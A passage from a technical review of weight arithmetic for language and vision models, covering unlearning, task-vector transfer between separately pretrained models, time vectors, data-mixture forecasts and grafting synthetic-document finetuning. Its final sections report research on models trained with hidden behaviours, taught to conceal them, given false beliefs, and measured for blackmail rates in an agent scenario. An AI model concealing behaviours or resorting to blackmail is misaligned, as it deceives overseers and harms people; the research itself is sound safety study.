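Zhou, Zytko and colleagues trace the remaining damage to the way NPO lowers probabilities. If the right answer has a logit of 3 and the wrong one a logit of 1, lowering the right answer's logit to −1 reduces its probability to 12%. Raising the wrong answer's logit to 5 reduces it by the same amount, but also teaches the model to favour the wrong answer more strongly. With a full vocabulary, this can disturb the scores of many unrelated words. They therefore lowered the logits of the unwanted words directly and kept training the model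 to predict the others. The model stayed mostly as useful as before and forgot roughly as much as it did with NPO.

A task vector from finetuning on whole sentences has a similar weakness, because it includes changes for the ordinary words as well as the fact, although these experiments do not test weight subtraction. Taking the difference in weights between two finetuned models, one trained with the true city and one with another city, might cancel some of those changes.

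Forgetting scores based only on a model's answers also don't measure how easily the fact could return. If unlearning lowers a margin from 2 to −0.5, the model stops giving the right answer, but any later training that raises the margin by more than 0.5 will restore that answer.

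## Moving weight differences between separately pretrained models

Each donor and host so far shared a common ancestor, and even two checkpoints from the same training run were sometimes too far apart for a weight difference to transfer. Developers would also like to reuse finetuning on models that started from different random weights, for instance when a new release replaces an old one and the finetuning data is gone. Simply adding the weight difference usually fails between such models, because a weight's position no longer indicates its function.

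### One function, several weight settings

Suppose that model A has two hidden units and computes

y = relu(x₁) + 2·relu(x₂)

where relu(x) means max(0, x). Its output weights are (1, 2). Model B computes the same function with its hidden units exchanged, so its first unit handles x₂, its second handles x₁, and its output weights are (2, 1). Finetuning then adds (1, 0) to A's output weights.

| Model | Output weights | Function |
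|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | relu(x₁) + 2·relu(x₂) |
| A, finetuned | (2, 2) | 2·relu(x₁) + 2·relu(x₂) |
| B | (2, 1) | relu(x₁) + 2·relu(x₂) |
| B + (1, 0) | (3, 1) | relu(x₁) + 3·relu(x₂) |
| B + (0, 1) | (2, 2) | 2·relu(x₁) + 2·relu(x₂) |

Adding A's difference to B unchanged strengthens the response to the wrong input. Exchanging the two entries first gives exactly the finetuned function.

In larger networks, a permutation matrix P reorders the hidden units of layer ℓ, and the next layer undoes the reordering:

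W′_ℓ = P W_ℓ, b′_ℓ = P b_ℓ, W′_(ℓ+1) = W_(ℓ+1) Pᵀ

Here b_ℓ is the layer's bias, a constant added to each unit. The function stays the same because the nonlinear step applies the same operation to every unit. If two models differed only in the order of their units, applying the right permutations to the task vector would make the transfer exact. Separately trained models also learn somewhat different features, so in practice even the best permutation makes the transfer only approximate.

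### Matching the hidden units

Git Re-Basin, which Ainsworth and colleagues published in 2023, looks for the permutations that make A's weights most similar to B's, measured by the sum of their dot products over all layers. In the example, keeping A's order gives a total of 4 and exchanging the units gives 7, so the method exchanges them. Finding the best combination of permutations for a deep network is computationally intractable, because each permutation also reorders the inputs of the next layer. Git Re-Basin therefore finds the best permutation for one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until no permutation changes. This is fast but does not guarantee the best overall match.

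Attention heads make it harder to match units between transformers. In *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release*, Rinaldi, Capitani and colleagues (2025) point out that if an attention block is treated as a single large layer, the permutation can mix units from different heads, and the permuted model then no longer computes the original function. Their method, TransFusion, first pairs whole heads and then matches units only within each pair. It compares heads by the singular values of their query, key and value matrices, which don't depend on the order of rows or columns, so heads can be paired before their units are matched.

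Skip connections carry the residual stream past each block and add it to the block's output, which causes another problem because the two must be in the same order. TransFusion inserts a reordering step into the donor's skip connections. This preserves the donor's function, but the host has no such steps, which is another reason the match is only approximate.

TransFusion needs no data. Rinaldi and colleagues tested it on two CLIP models that share the ViT-B/16 architecture but were pretrained on different collections of captioned web images. The table shows the change in the host's accuracy after adding the donor's task vector with λ = 1.

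| Task | Host alone | Unaligned | Git Re-Basin | TransFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 49.0% | −7.6 | +1.0 | +5.0 |
| DTD (textures) | 47.5% | −0.2 | −0.9 | +0.2 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 43.4% | −5.4 | +0.8 | +1.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 46.0% | −22.0 | +0.8 | +3.6 |

Matching prevents most of the damage. It kept the drop in accuracy on unrelated images below half a point, while the unaligned vector caused drops of up to 16 points. But the gains are tiny compared with those from finetuning. The finetuned donors scored well above 95% on every task except textures, where they reached 75%.

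### Keeping the changes that suit the host

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, 2025) introduces GradFix, which leaves the order of the weights alone and discards the changes that would hurt the host. It requires labelled examples of the task and two models with the same architecture. GradFix computes the gradient of the host's loss on each example, without updating any weights, to find whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the loss. It then keeps the entries of the task vector that move a weight in the direction that would reduce the loss on most examples, and sets the rest to zero.

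If g is the host's true gradient and m is the mask that it implies, the loss changes by approximately

g · λ(m∘τ) = −λ Σᵢ mᵢ|gᵢ||τᵢ| ≤ 0

so a small enough step cannot raise it. With only a few examples, some votes will be wrong. If each example independently has a 60% chance of giving the right sign for a weight, a hundred examples give the right majority with a probability of at least 86%.

This guarantee holds for any vector τ, even a random one. Masking ensures that the step is in a descent direction for the host's loss, but it doesn't ensure that the donor's finetuning made a useful contribution.

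Rinaldi and colleagues tested GradFix on five image tasks with one example per class. It raised the host's average accuracy from 54.4% to 64.5%. Finetuning the host on the same examples gave about 59.9%, and finetuning it on the full datasets gave 94.7%. They also moved task vectors from T5 v1.1 to FLAN-T5, a version that Google trained to follow instructions. With 50 examples per class, the average on five text-classification tasks rose from 43.5% to 58.5%, about a third of the gain from full finetuning. Few-shot finetuning gave no gain.

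Merging masked vectors from five differently pretrained models improved accuracy on the image tasks only slightly, to 67.4% from 65.9% with one donor. Adding the five vectors without masks lowered accuracy to 39.6%, well below that of the unmodified host.

### Rotating the weight difference

Permutations are a special case of orthogonal transformations, which include rotations and reflections. Whenever one matrix W reads a vector h, rotating h by an orthogonal matrix Q changes nothing if W rotates back:

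(hQ)(QᵀW) = hW

Two models may therefore represent the same information along different directions, not just in a different order. In transformers, the equation holds exactly only for some rotations, because normalisation layers can scale each coordinate separately.

Kawamoto, Endo and Kera (2025), in *Cross-Model Transfer of Task Vectors via Few-Shot Orthogonal Alignment*, learn one such matrix U for each changed layer and add UᵀΔWU to the host's weights, where ΔW is the donor's weight difference. Each U starts as the identity, and gradient descent adjusts it to lower the host's loss on labelled examples. A penalty keeps U nearly orthogonal, because an exactly orthogonal U preserves the size and rank of the difference.

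The donor and host were CLIP-type ViT-B/32 models pretrained on the image collections YFCC100M and LAION-400M. The researchers used 100 images from each of eight datasets, with ten altered versions of each image, and added all eight vectors to one host. Average accuracy was 51.8% for the host alone, 51.5% after adding the vectors unaligned, and 71.9% after alignment. Finetuning the host on the same images gave 72.9%. The paper has no figure for finetuning on the full datasets, so it is unknown how much of that gain the aligned vectors achieve.

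Alignment harmed accuracy less than few-shot finetuning on tasks with many classes. On pictures of 196 car models, where 100 images cannot cover every class, finetuning lowered accuracy from 74.5% to 63.3%, while the aligned vectors left it unchanged. Finetuning did better than alignment on traffic signs and house numbers.

### Aligning activations and gradients

One can also calculate the rotations directly, without training them. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, do this in a method called THESEUS. They run the same examples through the donor's base model and the host, and record what enters and leaves each layer. If the rows of X_A and X_B contain the two models' activations for the same tokens, the best orthogonal map between them is the solution to

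minimise ‖X_A R − X_B‖² subject to RRᵀ = I

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and it has a closed solution. One decomposes X_AᵀX_B into UΣVᵀ by singular value decomposition and takes R = UVᵀ. A map R_in computed from the layer's inputs and a map R_out computed from its outputs then convert the donor's difference:

τ_B = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in

In the two-unit example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) produce the hidden activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) in A, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in B. The solution is the matrix that swaps the two coordinates, so it turns the difference (1, 0) into (0, 1).

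The maps can be rectangular, so the host can be wider or narrower than the donor. THESEUS uses examples from the task but needs labels only to choose the scaling coefficient.

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, changed how the output map is computed. Their method, BiCo, begins from the way in which training forms a task vector. With plain gradient descent, the weight difference of a linear layer is

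τ = −Σₜ ηₜ gₜᵀxₜ

where xₜ is the input to the layer at step t, gₜ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, and ηₜ is the learning rate. Every term is a product of an input activation and an output gradient. BiCo therefore computes R_in from activations, as before, but R_out from gradients.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a small set of labelled examples forward and backward through both pretrained models.
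2. Record the input activations and output gradients at every layer.
3. Solve the Procrustes problem once for the activations and once for the gradients.
4. Convert the task vector with the formula above and add it to the host with λ = 1.

The derivation is idealised because it assumes plain gradient descent rather than an optimizer such as AdamW. BiCo also estimates the maps only at the pretrained weights, although x and g change during finetuning. Son and colleagues checked that the input activations stay similar.

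They also measured how similar the donor's and host's activations were. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) measures whether inputs that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other, and rotating one model's activations does not change the score. CKA was high between models with different pretraining, but the cosine similarity of their activations was close to zero. After rotation, the cosine similarity rose substantially. This fits the idea that separately pretrained models organise images similarly but along different directions.

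An ablation supports pairing activations with gradients. With 100 examples, BiCo averaged 79.7% on eight image tasks. Using gradients for both maps gave 65.6%, and aligning only the inputs gave 61.2%, slightly below the unmodified host's 62.2%.

### How much of finetuning's gain the methods recover

A useful measure of success is the share

(host with transferred difference − host alone) / (finetuned host − host alone)

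The table gives this share for two ViT-B/16 models, one pretrained on DataComp-XL and the other on LAION-2B, averaged over eight image tasks. Methods that use data had five examples per class. The last two columns come from the BiCo paper and the THESEUS paper.

| Method | Data from the task | Share, BiCo paper | Share, THESEUS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct addition | None | −26% | 1% |
| TransFusion | None | 5% | 4% |
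| GradFix | Labelled examples | 28% | 41% |
| THESEUS | Examples, with labels only to choose λ | 22% | 42% |
| BiCo | Labelled examples | 58% | – |

The two papers' results differ most for direct addition and THESEUS, probably in part because of the scaling coefficient. Rinaldi and colleagues search for the best coefficient and report results with it, so a harmful vector can be scaled down until it has almost no effect. The BiCo paper adds the unaligned vector at full strength. Its low share for THESEUS may therefore understate the method's potential, although BiCo's 58% exceeds both papers' estimates for THESEUS and required no search.

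Results for a wider host, ViT-B/16-plus, support the same conclusion. BiCo gained 18.9 points with 100 examples per task, 54% of the gain from finetuning. The best THESEUS result in its own paper was a gain of 10.7 points with 1,600 examples, or 34% of the gain from finetuning. With ten examples, BiCo achieved 12% of the finetuning gain, so the method depends heavily on having enough data to estimate the maps.

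The host can also have more layers than the donor. Son and colleagues moved vectors from the 12-layer ViT-B/16 to the 24-layer ViT-L/14 by pairing each host layer with the donor layer at the nearest relative depth. The host's average accuracy rose to 83.2%. The paper gives the starting average as 70.3%, but the eight scores it lists average 73.0%, so the gain was about 10 points rather than 13. This is 47% of the gain from finetuning.

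For language, they moved encoder updates from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large and trained a simple classifier on the result. With 50 examples, BiCo raised average accuracy on five tasks from 54.7% to 67.0%. With 200 examples, accuracy without transfer was higher than with 50, and BiCo's gain shrank from 12.3 points to 5.0.

Even a partial transfer can save training steps. Rinaldi and colleagues found that a host that already had a THESEUS vector needed 50 steps of finetuning to reach the accuracy that an ordinary host reached after 150. Both then converged to similar results.

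### Transfer or relearning

Most of these methods use examples from the task being transferred, so some of the gain could come from those examples rather than from the donor. TransFusion avoids this problem by using no data, but it also recovers the least.

Finetuning the host on the same examples shows how much it can learn from them without the donor. The learned rotations of Kawamoto and colleagues give no evidence of transfer by this test, because finetuning scored one point higher. Learning a rotation, like optimising a mask, is a form of training. An orthogonal 768 × 768 matrix, the size that fits this model's layers, has 294,528 free parameters, about half as many as the weight matrix it aligns. The donor may still have contributed something, such as protecting performance on tasks with many classes, but the average score cannot show this.

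GradFix did beat few-shot finetuning, but this does not settle the matter either, because GradFix might just be a better way to learn from a handful of examples. This is a serious possibility because a variant called sign forcing scored 64.2%, almost the same as GradFix's 64.5%. In sign forcing, the host's gradients determine the direction of every change, and the donor supplies only the sizes. For example, suppose that the task vector is (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) and the host's gradients favour raising all three weights. GradFix adds a multiple of (0.3, 0, 0.1), while sign forcing adds a multiple of (0.3, 0.2, 0.1).

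Rinaldi and colleagues also tried random signs, which gained nothing. That control removes the information from the host's gradients and so shows that GradFix needs it. To find out what the donor contributes, one has to do the reverse, keeping the examples and the procedure but replacing the task vector with one that contains nothing about the task. The donor's contribution is then

accuracy with the real vector − accuracy with the substitute

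The THESEUS experiments include such a control. On the wider host, a random update sent through the same maps gained between 0.2 and 0.4 points, while the real task vector gained between 5.8 and 7.9. The maps and examples alone therefore contributed almost nothing, which is good evidence that the gain came from the donor's finetuning. But random updates rarely affect CLIP much, and one added without any map also gained 0.2 points. The task vector of an unrelated task would be a stricter control, because it has the structure of real finetuning.

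BiCo has less opportunity to relearn the task than a trained rotation, because its maps come from comparing two pretrained models rather than from lowering the host's loss, although its gradients still depend on the labels. On the five image tasks it shares with the GradFix paper, BiCo averaged 77.4% with five examples per class, compared with 65.0% for few-shot finetuning of the same kind of host. The gap is large enough to suggest real transfer, although the two scores come from different papers. Sending another task's vector through BiCo's maps would test this directly.

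### Predicting whether a copied block will work

Knowing whether two models are compatible before a transfer would help. Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, proposes that copying a block of layers works to the extent that the donor's and host's representations overlap at the seam, where the copied block's output enters the host's own layers. Han measures this overlap with CKA and the Procrustes residual, the mismatch that remains after rotating one representation to fit the other as closely as possible.

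The theory assumes this relationship. It assumes that the probability that a graft preserves the host's function rises with the overlap between the two representations, and depends on them only through measures that ignore rotation. It also predicts that pretraining on similar material helps only by increasing overlap, and that explicit alignment helps most when overlap is low.

Han tested whether overlap predicts graft success with 135 grafts in Qwen2.5-0.5B. The donors were copies of the host with random changes of varying strength to some layers. A graft counted as successful if it less than doubled the host's perplexity, and 64% did. When a successful graft was compared with a failed one, the successful graft had the higher CKA 79% of the time, and the Procrustes residual distinguished them equally well. Grafts with low overlap almost always failed, but grafts near the output (layers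 20–21 of 24) failed even with a CKA of about 1. Han concludes that overlap is necessary but not sufficient, and that depth also matters.

The experiment provides little evidence about separately pretrained models. Stronger changes to a layer reduce its overlap with the original but also damage it, so a graft may fail because of that damage and not because the host cannot use the layer. "Success" here also means that the host stays as it was, and no graft could add a new ability because the donors had none that the host lacked. Han leaves testing distinct pretrained models to future work.

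The two-unit example shows why that test could give a different result. A and B have the same hidden activations in a different order, so their CKA is 1 and their Procrustes residual is zero. But copying A's first layer into B gives 2·relu(x₁) + relu(x₂), which is wrong because B's output weights match the opposite order. Perturbed copies of one model keep their hidden units in the same order, so high overlap can predict success for them. Between separate models, overlap can at most indicate whether a graft would work after alignment.

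Another of Han's experiments shows the same gap in a real model. Han re-initialised some of the middle layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, then trained the damaged model to match the original's representations. CKA rose to about 0.99, but perplexity was still 100 to 10,000 times worse than the original's. Training the model to match the original's output probabilities restored perplexity almost completely.

### "Grafting" by distillation

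In distillation, one model learns to match another model's outputs. The two models' weights don't need to correspond, so distillation also works across model families. *Knowledge Fusion of Large Language Models via Modular SkillPacks* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a method called GraftLLM. In one experiment, the source was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and the target was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has a different architecture and about a ninth as many weights.

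The source model generates training data, and the target learns from it through supervised finetuning and then preference optimisation. Du and colleagues subtract the target's original weights from its new ones and compress the difference into what they call a SkillPack. To compress it, they drop small changes in the embeddings and output layer, approximate the other matrices with low-rank ones, and store the numbers at lower precision. A target can have several SkillPacks, and a router chooses one for each input. In their tests of general knowledge and mathematics, the original target with a SkillPack added performed nearly as well as the fully finetuned target.

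A SkillPack is a compressed task vector of the target model. Adding it back is ordinary task arithmetic with a shared base and uses none of the source model's weights. The ability is transferred between model families through generated text and further training, so GraftLLM does not graft weights without training. Its results show that a learned ability can fit into a compact weight difference, but give no evidence that a weight difference from Qwen would have a useful effect when added to Llama.

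## Predicting the result of training that was never run

Weight arithmetic between models with a common ancestor can also estimate the result of a whole training run that never took place. The only way to check the estimate is to carry out that run.

### Interpolating between years

A model finetuned on text from one year does worse on text from other years. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2023), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, measured this with T5 models finetuned on single years of news text, news summaries and examples of political affiliation. Performance fell roughly in proportion to the number of years between the training and test data. They call the weight difference produced by finetuning on a single year or month a time vector.

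Time vectors for nearby years pointed in more similar directions than those for distant years. The similarity between two years' vectors correlated (0.63 to 0.87) with how well a model trained on one year's data performed on the other's.

A year with no training data might therefore lie between its neighbours in weight space. With vectors for the first and last years, τ₀ and τ_n, the estimate is

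θ_t ≈ θ_base + (1 − α)τ₀ + ατ_n

The table shows results for the three-billion-weight T5, averaged over the years in between. Lower is better for perplexity, and higher is better for F1 and ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary.

| Model | News text (perplexity) | Summaries (ROUGE-L) | Political affiliation (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finetuned on the first year | 13.92 | 38.56 | 0.689 |
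| Finetuned on the last year | 13.84 | 35.09 | 0.697 |
| Equal mixture of the two | 13.77 | 38.86 | 0.777 |
| Best mixture for each year | 13.75 | 40.11 | 0.794 |
| Finetuned on the tested year | 13.65 | 42.36 | 0.834 |

Measured from the better of the two outer-year models, the equal mixture achieved 58% of the gain from finetuning on the tested year for political affiliation, 37% for news text and only 8% for summaries. The best mixtures did better, but Nylund and colleagues found them by trying values of α on the year they wanted to predict. Someone with no data from that year would have to set α in advance, for example by how close the year is to each outer year, which would probably work fairly well because the best mixtures generally contained more of the nearer year.

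Predicting later years was less successful. Nylund and colleagues used analogies. They took a model trained for a task on an earlier year's data and added the difference in weights between models trained on unlabelled text from that year and from the target year. They tried 324 combinations of three coefficients and reported the best result for each target year. On many tasks, scaling the old task vector alone also helped, so part of the improvement did not come from the later year's text. The smallest T5 did not improve on political affiliation.

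Dong, Lyu and Ke (2025), in *Towards understanding evolution of science through language model series*, object that time vectors start from a model already pretrained on text of mixed dates. A T5 model finetuned on news from 2012 may still contain information about events in 2016, so it does not show what a model trained without later text would have been like. To avoid this, Dong and colleagues pretrained a model from scratch on scientific papers posted up to 2008, then continued training it on one year of papers at a time. This gives each model a clear cutoff date, but it requires the training that time vectors are meant to avoid.

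In *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026) applied time vectors to retrievers, which rank documents by their relevance to a question. They trained copies of the retriever Contriever to prefer Wikipedia text from 2018 or 2021, then interpolated between them, setting α by date. The table gives a ranking score out of 100 for questions that mention the year.

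| Retriever | 2019 questions | 2020 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original Contriever | 29.7 | 31.3 |
| Trained for 2018 | 31.3 | 24.6 |
| Trained for 2021 | 23.6 | 26.6 |
| Interpolated | 32.9 | 30.6 |

Interpolation beat both dated retrievers in both years, but for 2020 it only restored the score to about the original's level. Kim and colleagues also report that the best interpolation matched a retriever trained on the tested year, with both averaging 42.5. That figure is hard to reconcile with the scores for 2019 and 2020, and it depends on choosing α after seeing the results.

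The researchers then tried to predict a retriever for December 2023 by adding half the change from 2021 to 2022 to half the 2018 vector. The result scored 30.0, compared with 27.8 for the 2022 retriever and 42.5 for one trained on 2023. The gain may not come from extrapolation, because halving the 2018 vector moves the weights back toward the original Contriever, which scored 46.0 on questions from that month in the main comparison. Testing a retriever with only half the 2018 vector would show how much the added change contributed.

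### Forecasting the effect of a data mixture

A developer who wants to combine several datasets has to decide how much of each to use, and normally needs a separate training run to test each mixture. Merging needs only one run per dataset. If θᵢ is the model trained on dataset i, and the proportions αᵢ add up to one, the estimate for a mixture is

θ_mix ≈ Σᵢ αᵢθᵢ

As with adding task vectors, the estimate is exact for a single gradient step and becomes less accurate over many steps. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) relies on evidence that the approximation stays accurate while the weight changes are small.

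Time vectors gave a poor prediction in one case. Nylund and colleagues averaged the vectors for all years, which should approximate training on all the data together. With the smallest T5, the average had a perplexity of 34.7 on news text, while a model trained on all the years reached 29.2. The average was also slightly worse than the best single-year model, which had a perplexity of 34.5. On political affiliation, the average had an F1 score of 0.608, compared with 0.785 for joint training.

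A forecast can still be useful when its scores are inaccurate, as long as it ranks the data mixtures correctly. *Merge to Mix* (2025) acknowledges that merging may fail to approximate finetuning on a mixture, and relies only on a positive correlation between the merged models' scores and those of the finetuned models. *Scalable Data Ablation Approximations for Language Models through Modular Training and Merging* (2024) measured this correlation for perplexity. It was 0.935 for one group of mixtures that all contained the same Wikipedia data, and weaker in some other settings. In every setting, the mixture with the best predicted perplexity was one of the best when the researchers trained on it.

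*MergeMix* (2026) compared merged and trained models on maths and programming as the proportions of the data changed. The two sets of scores rose and fell together, with a consistent gap between them. The merged models' curves were also smoother, which the paper interprets as a sign that merging shows the data's effect with less noise. Confirming this would require repeating the real training runs to see whether their fluctuations averaged out.

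A forecast can correlate perfectly with the real results and still be inaccurate. For example, if merged models score 40, 44 and 48 on three mixtures and the trained models score 60, 62 and 64, the correlation is perfect, but the merged scores predict a gain of eight points from the worst mixture to the best when the real gain is four. Such a forecast is good enough for choosing a mixture, but not for deciding whether the gain is worth pursuing.

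### What a grafted belief assumes

Nutter and colleagues tried to predict the effect of adding synthetic documents to midtraining, which is harder because another long stage, post-training, comes afterward. Researchers use synthetic document finetuning to give models false beliefs, unusual values or hidden habits. If the documents are part of midtraining, researchers have to repeat post-training every time they change them. The usual shortcut is to train the post-trained model on the documents directly, but this tends to damage the model. Grafting is meant to avoid both problems by training the base model on the documents and adding the resulting weight difference to the post-trained model.

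Let Δ be the change that the documents make to the base model, and let U(θ) be the change that post-training makes when it starts from weights θ. Real midtraining followed by post-training gives

θ_real = θ_base + Δ + U(θ_base + Δ)

while the graft gives

θ_graft = θ_base + Δ + U(θ_base)

The graft reuses an update computed for a model that never saw the documents. Its error is the difference between the two post-training updates:

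θ_real − θ_graft = U(θ_base + Δ) − U(θ_base)

The error is zero if post-training makes the same change whether or not the model has learned the documents. The graft will overestimate the documents' effect if post-training partly undoes what the model learned from them, and underestimate it if post-training builds on that learning.

To see the size of the problem, suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0. Training on the documents raises it by 10, and post-training moves it 60% of the way from its current value toward 2, so U(θ) = 0.6(2 − θ).

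| Training | Final weight | Effect of the documents |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | 1.2 | – |
| Documents, then post-training | 5.2 | 4 |
| Graft | 11.2 | 10 |

Post-training removes 60% of the documents' effect in the real sequence, while the graft keeps all of it.

In a large network, post-training pulls some directions of weight change back more strongly than others. For a single gradient step on a post-training loss L, U(θ) = −η∇L(θ), and for a small Δ the error is approximately

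U(θ_base + Δ) − U(θ_base) ≈ −ηHΔ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place. If Δ lies in directions where HΔ is close to zero, the documents hardly affect the post-training step, and the graft is nearly exact. Real post-training takes many steps and often includes reinforcement learning, so this condition is only a guide.

### Beliefs, reality drift and preferences

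The main experiments used four sets of documents from AuditBench, a collection of models with hidden behaviours. The documents describe an AI system that, for example, cares strongly about animal welfare or promotes itself. They also mention companies and other entities that don't exist. Nutter and colleagues measured four things:

- Expression is how clearly the intended behaviour appears in answers to 200 prompts, as rated by another language model on a scale from 0 to 100.
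- Installed belief is the probability the model gives to "real" when asked whether the documents' invented entities are real or fictional.
- The reality gap is the average of that probability for real entities minus its average for made-up entities that appear in none of the documents. Reality drift is the amount by which training reduces this gap.
- Preference coherence is the average strength of the model's preferences between pairs drawn from 500 items. If P is the probability of preferring one item to the other, its strength is |2P − 1|, so a choice at random scores 0 and a certain one scores 100 after conversion to a percentage.

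The Qwen and Llama figures in the next table are averages over all four behaviours. The OLMo experiment covered only animal welfare and used the final Instruct model.

| Model and training | Expression | Installed belief | Reality gap | Preference coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, unmodified | 24.5 | 25.1 | 87.4 | 65.3 |
| Trained directly | 60.9 | 95.1 | 31.4 | 33.4 |
| Graft | 53.6 | 98.1 | 69.7 | 44.5 |
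| Llama-3.3-70B, unmodified | 27.2 | 38.5 | 78.0 | 84.8 |
| Trained directly | 74.6 | 94.8 | 22.6 | 41.6 |
| Graft | 42.5 | 97.8 | 66.1 | 73.3 |
| OLMo-3-32B, unmodified | – | 24.4 | 72.1 | 61.3 |
| Trained directly | 57.0 | 92.6 | 41.8 | 31.9–44.2 |
| Graft | 42.4 | 48.3 | 69.5 | 63.4 |

The range for OLMo covers updates trained at three points during or after post-training.

In Qwen and Llama, grafts installed the beliefs as strongly as direct training did and caused much less reality drift. Qwen's estimate of the chance that Harry Potter was real rose from 1% to 55% after direct training, but only to 25% after the graft. Grafts increased expression less than direct training did, especially in Llama, where the gain from direct training was about three times as large. A second training stage, which taught the models to conceal the behaviour, reduced Llama's average shortfall in expression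 from 32.1 points to 2.1.

The graft worked less well on OLMo. It kept almost all of the model's coherence but raised belief in the documents' invented claims only to 48.3%. When the models answered in their own words, a judge found this belief in 90% of cases after direct training and in none after the graft. In the Think version of OLMo, the figures were 100% and 10%. The claim that grafts install beliefs as strongly as direct training therefore does not hold for this family. The preserved coherence is also unsurprising, because a graft that installs little of a belief will do little damage.

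To address this problem, a separate experiment on Qwen stopped direct training early, once the model's belief in five false claims was about as strong as the graft's. One claim was that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Belief was then 84.2% for direct training and 81.8% for the graft. The reality gap was 60.3 points for direct training and 80.5 for the graft, and preference coherence was 33.1 and 60.1, respectively. The graft's advantage in Qwen therefore does not come from weaker learning.

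The OLMo experiment also helps show where the damage comes from. Nutter and colleagues trained updates on the model from before post-training and on versions from several later stages, then added each update to the other versions. Only the update trained before instruction tuning preserved coherence, and it did so at every later stage. An update trained after supervised finetuning still caused damage when added to the final model. Moving an update between versions was harmless in itself, so the damage depended on whether training on the documents came before instruction tuning.

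The advantage was smaller in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 284 billion weights. Direct training reduced the reality gap by 6.8 points, and the graft reduced it by 4.3. The graft avoided 61% of the loss in preference coherence. This test covered one behaviour and one training run.

Researchers can also limit the damage with less work by putting a special tag at the start of each training document, so that the model associates the content with the tag. In the Qwen tests, tags lowered belief in made-up entities from 58.8% to 27.7% in the directly trained model and from 23.2% to 9.7% in the graft. But they also reduced expression by about 10 to 13 points.

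### Comparison with real midtraining

The results so far show that grafting is gentler than direct training. To test whether it predicts the result of midtraining, Nutter and colleagues put a model through the real sequence of midtraining followed by post-training. They trained Qwen3-14B's base model on a mixture of about 40,000 documents on animal welfare and an equal amount of ordinary educational text, then gave it a short post-training of their own with 200,000 examples. A control model had the same training, but with ordinary text in place of the documents.

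The control makes it possible to remove the effect of the ordinary text from the graft. Let θ_mix be the base model after training on the mixture and θ_ctrl the base model after training on ordinary text alone. The researchers added θ_mix − θ_ctrl to the post-trained control, which gives

θ_ctrl + U(θ_ctrl) + (θ_mix − θ_ctrl) = θ_mix + U(θ_ctrl)

The real model is θ_mix + U(θ_mix), so the estimate differs from it only in the post-training update. Subtracting the original base instead of θ_ctrl would leave an extra θ_ctrl − θ_base in the result, which would count the ordinary training twice.

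| Measure | Control | Midtrained | Graft | Trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expression | 28.6 | 45.9 | 72.4 | 65.8 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 81.8 | 91.8 | 64.5 | 2.5 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 74.9 | 73.7 | 63.7 | 54.3 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 19.7 | 24.7 | 35.6 | 35.4 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5.0 | 7.4 | 31.8 | 47.0 |
| Preference coherence | 17.6 | 16.3 | 14.3 | 10.8 |

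The graft correctly predicted that the documents would make the model express more concern for animals, but it overestimated the increase. Midtraining raised expressed concern by 17.3 points over the control, while the graft raised it by 43.8, about two and a half times as much. Direct training came closer to the midtrained model on this measure, but it ruined the model's ability to do maths.

The graft also predicted some side effects incorrectly. Midtraining raised the school maths score by 10 points, while the graft lowered it by 17. Of the paper's 13 measures of ability and behaviour, the graft moved eight in the same direction as real midtraining, always by a larger amount, and five in the opposite direction. Some of these changes were very small.

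Belief in the documents' invented entities was almost equal in both models, at 94–95%, compared with 53% in the control. The midtrained model showed almost no reality drift, since its belief in unrelated made-up entities was only 5 points above the control's. That belief was 50% in the graft and 61% in the directly trained model. Post-training apparently preserved the intended belief while limiting its effects on behaviour and other beliefs. The graft lacked most of this limiting effect because its post-training update came from a model without the belief.

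The post-training in this comparison was much shorter than commercial post-training and produced a model with weak preferences. The control's preference coherence was 17.6, compared with 65.3 for the released Qwen3-14B. More thorough post-training could preserve the documents' effect better or erase more of it, so the graft's error may be larger or smaller in production models.

### Blackmail in a larger model

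A second test used models with 120 billion weights and more extensive post-training. Cho and colleagues had midtrained Nemotron Super on documents about an AI system's principles, trained a control on ordinary text, and released the models. Nutter and colleagues built a graft from the models as they were before supervised finetuning (SFT), then compared it with the midtrained model and the control in a scenario where an AI agent can resort to blackmail. The pre-SFT figures come from Cho and colleagues.

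| Stage | Control | Midtrained | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 19% | 0% | – |
| After SFT | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

The documents eliminated blackmail at first, but much of the improvement disappeared during post-training. After SFT, the midtrained model's blackmail rate was 5.5 points lower than the control's, a difference that could be due to chance with 400 samples per model. After reinforcement learning, it was 12.5 points lower. The graft suggested reductions of 35.8 and 44.8 points.

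Nutter and colleagues argue that the graft shows the direction of the documents' effect, and that post-training does not erode the grafted effect because the graft is added afterward. They do not present it as a replacement for midtraining. The graft after reinforcement learning also reused the control's update for that stage, so neither stage of post-training acted on a model that contained the documents' effect.

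Because a graft avoids erosion, it might preserve the benefit of the documents better than midtraining does, which is useful to a developer who wants to modify a finished model. But avoiding erosion is a problem for a developer who wants to predict what midtraining would achieve, because erosion affects that result. Based on the graft, they would expect the documents to almost eliminate blackmail, whereas the model that was actually midtrained still blackmailed in about a third of cases.

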